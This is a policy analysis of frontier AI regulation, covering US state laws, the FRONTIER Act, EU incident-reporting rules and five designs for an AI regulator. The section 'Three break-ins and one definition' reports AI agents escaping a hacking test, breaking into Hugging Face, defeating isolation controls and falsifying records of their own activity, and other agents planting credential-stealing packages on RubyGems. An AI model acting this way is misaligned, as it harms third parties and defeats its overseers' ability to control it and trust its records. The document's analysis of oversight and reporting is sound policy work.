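A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it can leave out a dangerous model because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* predicts that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations will soon be more capable than today's best models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but could only raise it, even though the gains are a reason to lower it.

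The state laws and the federal bill use financial tests that select different companies. The state tests use revenue in the previous year. The federal bill counts a developer as "large" if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would be large only under the state laws.

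The top federal tier would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, that risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

This test weighs a broad range of benefits against catastrophic risks alone. Suppose a model is expected to save 1,000 lives, but also to cause 200 deaths through catastrophes and 1,500 through smaller incidents. It passes because 1,000 is more than 200, even though it is expected to cause 700 more deaths than it prevents. Liability law or another regulator might still deal with the smaller incidents, but the outside assessor would have no duty to include them in the comparison.

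### What the responsible bodies can do

Assigning a risk to a public body doesn't always give that body the power to reduce it. The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses the framework's risk thresholds.

A state attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois will also require annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the audits and the frameworks.

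None of the three laws expressly lets the office that receives the reports withdraw a model because it is dangerous. This is close to a gap in the strict sense, because the office must review incidents but has little power to prevent the next one. The laws may still reduce risk if developers become more careful when they have to publish their plans, but they are too new for anyone to have measured this.

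According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

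The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which would remove the backup that overlapping regulators can provide. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state rules would lose their force immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

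The agencies given these powers also have other duties, which may affect how they use the powers. New York's department supervises banks and insurers, and California's office prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so its new Under Secretary would work inside a department with a stake in the industry's growth. Congress separated nuclear safety regulation from nuclear promotion in 1974 to avoid a similar conflict.

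### Three break-ins and one definition

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved joined the attack.

Two earlier incidents later became public. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal used for the country's Medicare scheme was breached. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about RubyGems, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

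Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

1. Death or serious harm to someone's health.
2. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. A breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights.
4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

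LawAI argues that, on a literal reading, the Hugging Face attack meets none of these criteria. Hugging Face is not yet critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests that the attack injured anyone or breached fundamental rights seriously enough to qualify. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

The same reading would probably exclude RubyGems, because stolen credentials are not physical objects either. The Australian portal is harder to classify. A public health service looks more like critical infrastructure, but an intruder who only copied records would not have disrupted it irreversibly. Exposing patients' records could breach their privacy, but the third test concerns duties under EU law, which may not protect records held by the Australian government.

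The definition of a serious incident fits these cases badly because legislators wrote it for the original proposal, which covered AI *systems* (products set up for particular uses). After the release of ChatGPT, they added duties for the developers of the underlying *models* but left the definition unchanged.

The European Commission has tried to address this gap with guidelines. They count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and one of their examples is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a model can carry out such a breach as well as be its target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach, but neither document binds the courts.

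Under the wider reading, whether an incident is reportable depends on how serious the breach was. At Hugging Face, the agents defeated the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from each other, and some falsified records of their own activity. At RubyGems, the attempts to steal credentials support reporting, and the case would be stronger if any had succeeded. For the Australian portal, the answer would depend partly on what the agents reached and whether they had evaded controls to reach it.

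A second limit is that the act broadly covers only models on the EU market. The main attacker at Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model not meant for release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same damage.

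American law would treat the Hugging Face attack in several ways:

| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws once in force | Only if the agents' deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Probably, as a loss of control |

Both answers assume that at least one of the models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, which outsiders cannot confirm for the internal model. The state laws also exclude deception during a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI would still have to judge how much the deception had increased the risk of a catastrophe, and LawAI doubts that any developer could do so with confidence.

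The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement that a loss of control must hurt somebody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, concludes that developers would have to report any escape from a test environment. That seems a natural reading, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent it quickly stopped was never out of control.

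OpenAI's behaviour doesn't show how much these definitions matter. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack even though a literal reading of the act might not have required it to, but by then Hugging Face had suffered a serious intrusion that OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Its silence about RubyGems fits a narrow reading of the duty, though the company may also have thought the incident minor.

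LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count as incidents, as do near misses that reveal a greater risk. It also suggests protecting developers that report incidents from penalties, as aviation regulators do. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition of an incident for SB 53. LawAI proposes listing events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. LawAI would also require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

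LawAI also wants California's emergency office to be able to add new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature. EPA had a similar power over its list of hazardous chemicals but did not use it for ammonium nitrate, even after the explosion at West, Texas. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

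### Two institutes change their names

Governments also don't need to pass a law to change which AI risks their own experts study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

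Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including for possible back doors and foreign influence, and to resist what the government saw as burdensome foreign regulation.

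The institutes' published work suggests that their new names changed less than the announcements implied. In November 2024, before either was renamed, they jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards, all of which would fit a security institute. After its renaming, the British institute continued to study some social effects, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered political persuasion and people's use of AI for emotional support.

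The American centre's output shows a clearer change. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared the abilities and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models, and measured how often the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This fits the new instructions on foreign systems, though DeepSeek's sudden success earlier that year might have prompted a similar study under the centre's old name. Publications are also an incomplete guide to the institutes' work, because the institutes share some results only with companies and governments.

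Both institutes evaluate models but cannot impose fines or block releases. Their access to unreleased models has depended largely on agreements with developers. When an institute drops bias from its work, discrimination law does not change, but the public loses a source of expert evidence that regulators could have used.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have given the American centre a larger role. Congress had never formally authorised the centre, and the draft would have done so, with $100 million a year for three years. According to LawAI, it would also have moved the centre out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and had it oversee developers' disclosures and outside assessors. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to the new Under Secretary instead.

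### How Congress divides the subject

The 269-page draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school lessons and worker training as well as the safety of frontier models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. So the sponsors split it up and sent each part to the committee responsible for its subject.

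The Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had not had a hearing by mid-September. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by then. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December.

Splitting the draft into separate bills made them easier to process but could separate decisions that should be made together. For example, one committee can approve money for testing AI systems while another is still deciding who must act on the results. Congress had the same problem in 1997, when separate subcommittees funded only parts of a joint plan against water pollution.

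Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which renewed interest in a committee that could consider AI as a whole. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. This fits Freeman and Rossi's account of committees competing for control of agencies, although a chair could also reasonably worry that another committee would slow legislation.

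In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the committee. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents, but caucuses are informal and cannot send bills to the floor.

The bills awaiting the new Congress would also divide AI risks among several departments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals on frontier models, data centres, cybersecurity, jobs and civil rights. One would give energy regulators a role in protecting customers from the cost of supplying data centres. Another would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for using AI agents securely.

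Two of the proposals could conflict. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, Homeland Security could order a shutdown after such an incident but might have to wait for Commerce to restrict a model that posed an imminent risk.

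## How wide to draw the scope of an AI safety regulator

If the new Congress decides to regulate frontier models, it will have to choose which of their effects the regulator must consider. Most proposals resemble one of five designs:

1. A regulator for catastrophes only.
2. A catastrophe regulator that must also weigh a list of side effects.
3. One agency for every kind of harm from AI.
4. A central body for the models, with existing regulators responsible for their use in each sector.
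5. A standards body that the industry pays for and the government supervises.

These bodies would treat the same harm quite differently:

| Harm | Catastrophes only | With listed side effects | One agency | Central and sector bodies | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted by the central body | Counted |
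| A hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Counted by the health regulator | Probably not counted |
| A restriction takes a useful tool away from people defending computer networks | Not counted | Counted if listed | Counted | Counted if the bodies consult each other | Depends on its tests |

### A regulator for catastrophes only

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for general-purpose models that could severely endanger public safety. The group of 24, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted safety standards, a register of developers and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They called this "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and wanted other measures for the harms of existing systems.

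The paper's proposed scope leaves out specialised models. In one experiment it cites, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and the system proposed more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The paper suggests that more targeted laws would suit such systems better. A regulator with this scope would depend on other bodies to cover them, much as the NRC depends on OSHA and EPA to cover a tank of acid that has not yet entered the uranium process.

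ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a much stronger version. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the former U.S. AI Safety Institute into an independent agency that would issue three kinds of licence:

- *Training.* Developers would need this licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to show how they would manage its risks and shut it down.
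- *Compute.* Cloud providers and data centres that perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need this one, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers.
- *Application.* Companies that build a product on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and sector.

A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would take more than three years to train a model at the 10²⁵ threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many centres that could not train such a model quickly on their own, though several together might. The agency could also ban certain abilities, such as improving other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds. It would mainly aim to prevent catastrophe and human extinction, but ControlAI would also let it set product safety standards.

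Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has suggested a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge for an order. On this description, the power would not cover a model that helped people make nerve gas, because the list leaves out chemical weapons.

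Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

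A regulator concerned only with catastrophes has no easier goal to turn to. This is an advantage because AI disasters are rare, so Congress can't easily measure how well an agency prevents them, and Biber's theory predicts that an agency will neglect goals that are hard to measure if it also has easier ones. But such a regulator would leave frequent, smaller harms to others, and would have little reason to study the harm its own restrictions caused.

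### Limits on a model's hacking ability

A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in, or help the software's owner repair the flaw first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks pushed American officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anderljung and colleagues thought such tools might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders could find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploited them. Limiting this ability therefore reduces the target risk, misuse, but may create a countervailing risk by depriving defenders of a tool.

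Suppose a country suffers 100 serious cyberattacks a year. If everyone could use a new model, attackers would carry out 60 more and defenders would prevent 40. The developer could instead offer *tiered access*, giving the full model only to people it has checked, such as security staff at banks and hospitals, and a weaker version to everyone else. Suppose defenders then keep 70% of their benefit, while attackers keep 10% of theirs by stealing accounts or lying about who they are.

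| Policy | Attacks added by misuse | Attacks prevented by defenders | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Block the ability for everyone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tiered access | 6 | 28 | 78 |

A regulator that counts only misuse will block the ability for everyone. It will reject tiered access because that adds 6 attacks, even though tiered access leaves the country with 22 fewer attacks in total. If the regulator is satisfied with any policy that adds at most 10 attacks, it may accept tiered access, but it still has no reason to consider how many defenders qualify.

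A wider regulator would need to estimate how much attackers and defenders each gain from the model, and what share of those gains survives the checks. If *a* is the number of attacks that misuse would add under open release, *d* the number that defenders would prevent, and *t* and *s* the shares that remain under tiered access, tiered access does better than a block when

*sd* > *ta*

In the example, checks prevent more attacks than a block only if defenders keep more than 15% of their benefit. If the checks were so demanding that only a few large companies passed, and defenders kept just 10%, there would be 102 attacks, slightly more than under a block. The regulator would therefore need to know whether a small hospital or a town's water company could get access.

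It would also need to know what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose a foreign model, which defenders don't trust, already lets attackers carry out 30 of the 60 extra attacks. A block then leaves 130 attacks a year, open release leaves 120, and tiered access still does best at 105. The misuse-only regulator would still choose the block, because blocking produces the least misuse.

Timing complicates these estimates because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, whereas a water company may take months to install a fix. A staged release could give defenders a head start. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary arrangement of this kind, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. If those partners include the companies that maintain widely used software,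 they may be able to fix some flaws before the public gets the model.

Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would review a model's dangerous abilities. He also wants more staff and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals, water systems and power grids defend themselves. Unless the rules give CISA a say, an NSA recommendation could deprive those organisations of a useful tool without anyone estimating the loss. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it may not want every security flaw fixed.

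### A duty to weigh listed side effects

Congress could keep the catastrophe regulator but require it to estimate certain side effects of its restrictions, and let it act on what it finds. No prominent proposal takes exactly this form. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, comes closest. It proposes that any new testing body have protected funding for assessing effects on rights such as privacy, and reserve seats for public interest groups. Somebody would then be more likely to measure side effects, but the body would not have to change a decision because of them.

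The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to analyse side effects and sometimes allows it to relax a limit because of them. A similar clause for AI could list effects on network defenders, users' privacy and competition between developers. A short list would be safer than a duty to study every side effect because, as the asbestos case shows, each additional risk gives a rule's opponents something else to challenge. The list should cover helpful side effects as well as harmful ones, or the analysis will tend to favour doing nothing.

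Tiered access shows why privacy might belong on the list. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and 50,000 of them want its advanced security tools. Checking everyone's identity would mean collecting 10 million documents that a thief could steal. Checking only the 50,000 might stop nearly as much misuse, but a regulator that ignored privacy would have no reason to prefer the smaller collection.

Safety rules can also reduce competition. A $20 million review would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Exempting small companies protects them, but one of them might still release a dangerous model. Competition also matters for safety, because if only a few developers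 survive, more hospitals and banks will depend on the same model and be exposed to the same faults.

### One agency for every AI harm

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that their bills, introduced in September 2026, would halt the development of advanced AI until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. Despite the department's broad name, the powers The Standard describes mostly concern advanced systems, so its scope may be closer to ControlAI's than to that of an agency for all AI harms.

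The bills are unlikely to become law for now. The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing, and Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

A regulator responsible for every AI harm would first need a definition of AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that no existing definition works well enough for this purpose. Most cover harmless systems, such as programs that play games. Some leave out dangerous ones. For example, a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians may not count as intelligent, because it doesn't achieve its goals. Schuett recommends that lawmakers instead name the risks they want to reduce, and then the technical methods, uses or abilities that cause them.

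The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raises a related problem in its study of what an AI regulator could learn from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If building an AI system for its own use makes a company part of the AI industry, then Walmart is an AI company. Many other companies buy a system and modify it. Existing agencies also regulate some uses of AI. The FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission applies its law on deceptive practices to AI. Congress would have to transfer this work to the new agency or find a way for the agencies to share it.

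A transfer could do more harm than good. A hospital regulator needs to understand medicine at least as much as AI, and some harms need tools that no safety inspector has. Crowell & Moring describe bills that would pay for retraining workers and make data centres disclose their energy and water use. The new agency might also neglect catastrophes, because it could count the complaints about biased hiring software that it resolved each month but not the disasters it prevented.

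### A central body for models and sector regulators for uses

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests dividing the work between a national AI regulator and existing sector regulators. It distinguishes *upstream* safety, which concerns what a model can do in general, from *downstream* safety, which concerns what happens when people use it in a particular place. For example, a care-home robot must not press too hard on a frail resident, while the most important precaution for a factory robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance workers approach.

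Context also affects how good a model has to be. In safety engineering, a target may allow no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. In some of the upstream tests that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, mostly of models from 2024, tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to.

A maritime regulator would assess an AI system that plans ships' routes. McDermid and colleagues point out that this regulator has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks outside shipping. The national regulator would handle uses that belong to no sector, such as influencing an election, and would advise the sector regulators on how models fail. It would also watch for faults that affect several sectors, such as one that disables train, ship and aircraft booking systems at the same time.

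Sector regulators could easily miss a flaw in a model that several sectors share. If the flaw kills 10 people a year in each of six sectors, and each regulator acts only when a flaw kills at least 20 a year in its own sector, none of them will act, although 60 people die each year. McDermid and colleagues want sector regulators to report problems that reach beyond their own field. But NRC inspectors have a similar duty to report industrial hazards to OSHA, and it remains a secondary part of their job. Requiring sector regulators to report every death linked to a shared model, and the national regulator to reply, would help.

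The developer, rather than any one hospital or shipping company, would usually have to correct the flaw. So the central body would need the power to order a change to the model and an understanding of how that change might affect other uses of the model. If the change made the model refuse to discuss drug doses, fewer patients might poison themselves, but pharmacists might lose a useful check on their work.

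ControlAI's application licence could support this arrangement. A company would have to declare each intended sector and get any approvals that sector requires. This should stop a developer from getting approval for one narrow use and then selling the model for everything else.

### A standards body funded by the industry

The proposal with the most visible industry support is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea. According to Nguyen and colleagues,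 Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published the proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

Hassabis's body would work in stages:

1. It would set benchmarks and treat any model that reached them as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its code was open.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
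3. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among leading developers. It would exempt models below the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents this exemption as a way to avoid the accusation that big companies are using regulation to hold back smaller rivals. The mandatory stage would probably need a new law, because Trump's June order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

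The choice of tests would largely determine which risks the body counted. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will distrust the body if it tests only for what "companies and security agencies fear" and ignores public worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. This is a fair criticism of Hassabis's list, though he allows for "other high-risk domains". His board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he reserves no seats for people the technology might harm.

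A regulator's source of funding may matter as much as its board. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. AI Now raises the same worry about the FDA. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, and notes that the FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them. A regulator funded this way may hesitate to add a risk to its reviews if that would make them slower or more expensive.

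Under Nguyen and colleagues' proposal, companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral sources would fund the work of deciding what counts as safe. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

They also identify a countervailing risk from the testing itself. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and an enemy could learn from its findings which dangerous abilities to look for. They therefore propose separate levels of secrecy for general ratings, findings for the developer and details of dangerous abilities. A standards body that considered only the dangers of the models themselves could overlook the danger of collecting so much information in one place.

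Hadfield (2026) objects in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that FINRA has a monopoly and so faces little pressure to invent better methods. She prefers an idea from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not help terrorists build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Private regulators would compete to design tests for that outcome, and developers would have to hire one. The government could take away the licence of a private regulator that failed to achieve the outcome.

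Competition between private regulators might produce better tests, but it could also make a narrow scope more harmful. A private regulator attracts customers by being cheaper and less burdensome, so it has a reason to skip any risk the government has not specified. Clark and Hadfield saw credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about private regulation, and found more encouraging examples in medical devices and British legal services.

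### Where the nuclear and chemical comparison holds

A nuclear regulator can roughly estimate the cancer risk from a given dose of radiation, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the risks of a frontier model. Hadfield notes that drug companies know which risks to test for and how to run a clinical trial, whereas attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from AI models are largely improvised. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI could threaten human existence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the idea.

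An AI regulator therefore can't find the best level of strictness by adding up expected deaths, and it can't use the curves in the earlier model of one rule and two risks to estimate how much harm a narrow mandate would do. But it can often work out how large an effect would have to be to change its decision, as with the 15% figure for tiered access. Chemical regulators face similar uncertainty, and EPA has had to set limits based on little more than animal experiments.

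A frontier model can be used in hospitals, banks and ships at once, and its developer may not know about every use. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. A uranium plant is a fenced site, and its regulator knows roughly who works inside and who lives nearby. Even so, one decision at a nuclear site can affect risks in several jurisdictions. This lesson applies more strongly to frontier models, because a single change to one may affect risks in dozens of jurisdictions.

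AI also changes faster than most laws. After the leak at Sequoyah Fuels in 1986, the NRC took 14 years to add chemical hazards to its rules for many fuel plants. Hassabis wants the body he proposes to update its tests about every three months. Congress cannot work at that speed, so an AI regulator will need more freedom to change its own rules than nuclear and chemical regulators have usually had.

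Outsiders also know less about frontier models than about older technologies. A government can buy a car and crash it, and the science of radiation is public. But Hadfield points out that most knowledge of frontier models sits inside the companies that build them, and few outsiders can afford to build one for comparison. A regulator that does not have to consider a side effect may never ask for the data that would reveal it, and nobody else may be able to detect it.

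### Changing the scope later

Most of the proposals let somebody adjust which models the regulator covers. ControlAI would have an expert board set the thresholds, and under the House version of the Sanders and Casar proposal, the new secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year. But changing a compute threshold does not change which harms the regulator covers, so a regulator limited to catastrophic risks could lower its threshold tenfold and still ignore privacy.

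Congress could let the regulator add risks to its mandate. The regulator might never use this power, just as EPA never used its own to cover ammonium nitrate, so the law should also require it to make decisions. For example, the law could let other agencies and the public nominate a risk, and give the regulator six months to either accept it or publish its reasons for refusing. A court could then review those reasons, as it can when FERC rejects a wildlife agency's advice. The regulator should also be able to remove risks that prove unimportant, or its list would keep growing and take up staff time.

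Courts may not uphold a regulator's broad power to add risks to its mandate. AI Now points to the end of the *Chevron* doctrine and warns that judges expect clear permission from Congress on questions of great economic or political importance. It advises Congress to state expressly that the agency may interpret unclear terms. Judges might still reject the power if they thought Congress had handed over its own job of making law. A safer clause would probably specify what kind of risk the regulator may add, such as a serious danger to life from a general-purpose model, and what evidence it needs to do so.

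Congress could also require a full review of the mandate every few years. Nguyen and colleagues want the body's charter to require regular revisions to its methods and to state that its early results are provisional. A review works better if the regulator keeps its powers while Congress considers changes. If the powers expired on a fixed date, companies could demand concessions in return for supporting renewal, much as the FDA has to bargain over its fees.

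The regulator may need to collect information about more models than it can restrict. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of large models. The threshold for registration would depend on the limits of the government's knowledge rather than on the point at which models become dangerous. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained and tested each model and what they knew about its risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly halt its use. Officials at the register could also warn a health or transport regulator about risks outside the AI regulator's mandate.
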